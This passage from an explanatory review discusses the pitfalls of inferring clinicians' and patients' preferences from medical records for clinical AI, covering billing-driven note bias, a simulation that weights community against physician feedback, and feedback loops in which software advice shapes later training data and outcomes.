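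Even a note written that night may be shaped by billing and legal concerns, because hospitals use notes to support bills and doctors may need them as a defence in court. *Learning from Disagreement* points out that some contracts meant to reward good results still pay partly according to diagnosis codes, which gives clinics a reason to record more illness. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to write down every danger she considered and leave out her doubts. A language model might then overestimate how sick the patient was and how cautious the doctor was. None of these studies measures how large such distortions are.

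### Asking people for their goals

Developers could ask people about their goals directly instead of inferring them from notes. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study from March 2026, explores how software might combine the answers of patients' communities and physicians. It uses 10,000 artificial cases, each with a correct answer, such as whether a patient will take a medicine. The software makes one prediction from a description written for the community and another from a description written for physicians. It mixes the two using a weight α, which ranges from 0 (only the physicians' version) to 1 (only the community's). It then adjusts α according to how often each simulated group endorses the result.

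The weight α moved towards physicians as the community's feedback became noisier, and towards the community as the physicians' feedback became more biased. But when only one group's feedback was unreliable, the α that won the most approval was usually near 0 or 1, although predictions were most accurate when α was between about 0.4 and 0.6.

No real patients or physicians took part. More importantly, every simulated case has a correct answer, so any disagreement means that someone is wrong. That isn't true of the paper's own example of a real disagreement, which comes from a survey about cholesterol drugs. Patients ranked how they would take the drug and how often as the second and third most important of six features, while providers ranked these two last. Neither group was mistaken, so more accurate feedback couldn't settle whose ranking the software should follow.

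### Advice that comes back as preference

Once clinicians use treatment software, its advice affects the records used to train later versions. Suppose doctors are evenly split between giving fluid and a vasopressor, and the software starts recommending the vasopressor for every patient. If a fifth of doctors follow any recommendation and the rest choose as before, the vasopressor's share rises to 60%. A model fitted to the new records with β = 1 will infer that doctors value it 0.4 points more than fluid. If the software then recommends it more insistently and two-fifths of doctors follow, the share rises to 70% and the inferred preference to 0.85, even though the doctors' aims haven't changed.

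In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

The advice may also have influenced physicians who rejected it. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), but these neighbouring choices were much more often optimal than choices further away. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, whereas always following it would have been optimal 31.8% of the time.

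*Learning from Disagreement* treats a small change to a recommendation as especially informative, partly because it suggests that the recommendation was nearly right. But a physician may stay close to a poor recommendation because she started from it. In that case, the direction of her change is better evidence of what she wanted than its size.

Giving experienced clinicians more weight would only partly solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

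Doctors don't always copy what software tells them into their notes, however. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's report about the patient. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had no report, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying the report, though a classifier could miss small or occasional changes.

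In ordinary records, a suggestion that a doctor accepted looks the same as something she wrote herself. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging every entry that began as a software suggestion with the model version and whether the clinician changed the suggestion. A researcher could then check how much the inferred preferences depend on these entries. But deleting the accepted suggestions would create a new bias, because it would leave out the cases where doctors agreed with the software. The tags would also miss cases where a doctor rejected a suggestion but chose something close to it.

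Patients' outcomes can't fully correct the problem either, because advice changes them too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If doctors respond with fluid and the pressure holds, the prediction looks wrong because it helped them prevent the fall. If software stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so their responses can't show whether dropping it was a mistake.

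The most direct remedy is to hide the advice for some randomly chosen patients and learn preferences from those decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues did this with one written case for each physician. Hiding advice is harder to justify on a ward. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* considers the same remedy for checking whether predictions remain accurate, and points out that withholding the software's output may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on it.
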